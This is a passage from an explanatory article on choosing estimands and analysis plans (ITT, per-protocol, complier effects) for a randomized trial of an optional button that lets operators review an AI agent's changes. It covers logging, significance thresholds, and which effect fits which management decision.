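| Strategy | What the firm would estimate |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The effect of the offer, whether or not operators skip reviews (ITT) |
| Hypothetical | The effect if operators had followed the rule of use (per-protocol) |
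| Principal stratum | The effect on tasks that operators review because of the offer (complier average causal effect) |
| Composite | The effect on a combined outcome that counts a skipped review as a failure |
| While on treatment | The effect on incidents that occur before an operator stops using the tool |

A study can use different strategies for different events. For example, the firm might accept skipped reviews as part of normal use but want to know how the tool performs when its servers work. It could then exclude from both arms every task that arrived during an outage.

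ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, a trade summary of the final guideline, says that researchers should report the number and timing of intercurrent events in each arm and record any change to the estimand as a protocol amendment.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* likewise recommends tracking actual use, making ITT the primary analysis, and reporting the effect of assignment separately from the effect among people who used the AI. But it calls the complier analysis a "sensitivity check", which is wrong in the FDA's terms because a sensitivity analysis must target the same estimand as the main analysis. If the ITT effect is −0.3 points and the complier effect is −3.0, the two results don't conflict, and neither confirms the other.

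The guidelines' example defines compliance as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. This is also risky, because counting light users as non-compliers would exaggerate the estimated effect on compliers.

A plan for the imaginary firm might look like this:

1. **Name the estimand.** Management wants to know whether to buy the button and leave its use optional. The primary estimand is therefore the difference in incident risk across all tasks between operators with the button and operators without it.
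2. **Define use.** A task counts as reviewed if the operator presses the button before the agent's change takes effect. The team also calculates the share of each operator's tasks that they review.
3. **Log every step.** For every task, including skipped ones, the software records the offer, the kind of task and the operator's workload. If there is a review, it also records when the result appeared and what the operator did next. Operators choose a reason for a skip from a short list on a random sample of tasks in the offered arm, since asking every time could itself encourage use.
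4. **Make the ITT analysis primary.** Every task stays in its operator's assigned arm, and the standard error allows for clustering by operator.
5. **State the per-protocol rule.** Operators must review every production task before the change takes effect and must stop the agent after a warning unless they record a reason to continue. A task during an outage still complies.
6. **Specify the complier analysis.** The team divides the ITT effect by the difference in use between the arms and reports both numbers. It also recalculates the result on the assumption that the button alone changes the risk on unreviewed tasks by up to 0.1 points in either direction.
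7. **Fix the outcome audits.** Before launch, the team chooses how many tasks to audit in each arm and how to hide the arm from auditors.

The guidelines recommend publicly registering such a plan before collecting data, along with ways the tool might fail. One of these should be non-adoption, with a test for detecting it. For example, the firm could decide in advance that take-up below 5% after two months counts as a failed launch, so that no one can later call the same figure a promising start.

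The guidelines also propose a stricter significance threshold of *p* < 0.005 for new claims about AI. The invented trial's ITT result, with a *p*-value of about 0.009, would not meet it. Meeting that threshold with 80% power would take about 39,000 tasks per arm instead of 23,000. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 participants per group, but this exception is too lenient for rare incidents, because 1,000 control tasks would produce only about 15.

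### Matching the effect to the decision

Managers who plan to make a tool compulsory should not assume that everyone will comply. Agte, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Information, and Reminders for Bureaucrats*, studied a school programme in the Dominican Republic that 83% of schools had implemented in its original trial. When the Ministry of Education later ordered schools to run it, only 37% of those in the new experiment's control group verifiably did. A per-protocol estimate assumes full compliance, so it would not account for such a shortfall.

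| Decision | Effect to estimate | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the tool and leave its use optional | ITT effect of the offer | Randomise access by operator, or by site if there are enough sites |
| Buy the tool and coach people to use it | ITT effect of the tool and coaching together | Randomise the whole package |
| Send reminders about a tool that everyone has | ITT effect of the reminder | Randomise the reminder |
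| Change the default | ITT effect of the new default | Keep a random group on the old default |
| Improve the tool's detection or make it easier to use | Complier average causal effect, reported with take-up | Randomise access and log every step |
| Choose which cases a compulsory rule should cover | Per-protocol effect of each possible rule | Record what influences use, then weight the cases |
| Make that rule compulsory | ITT effect of imposing the rule | Randomise the rule by operator or team |
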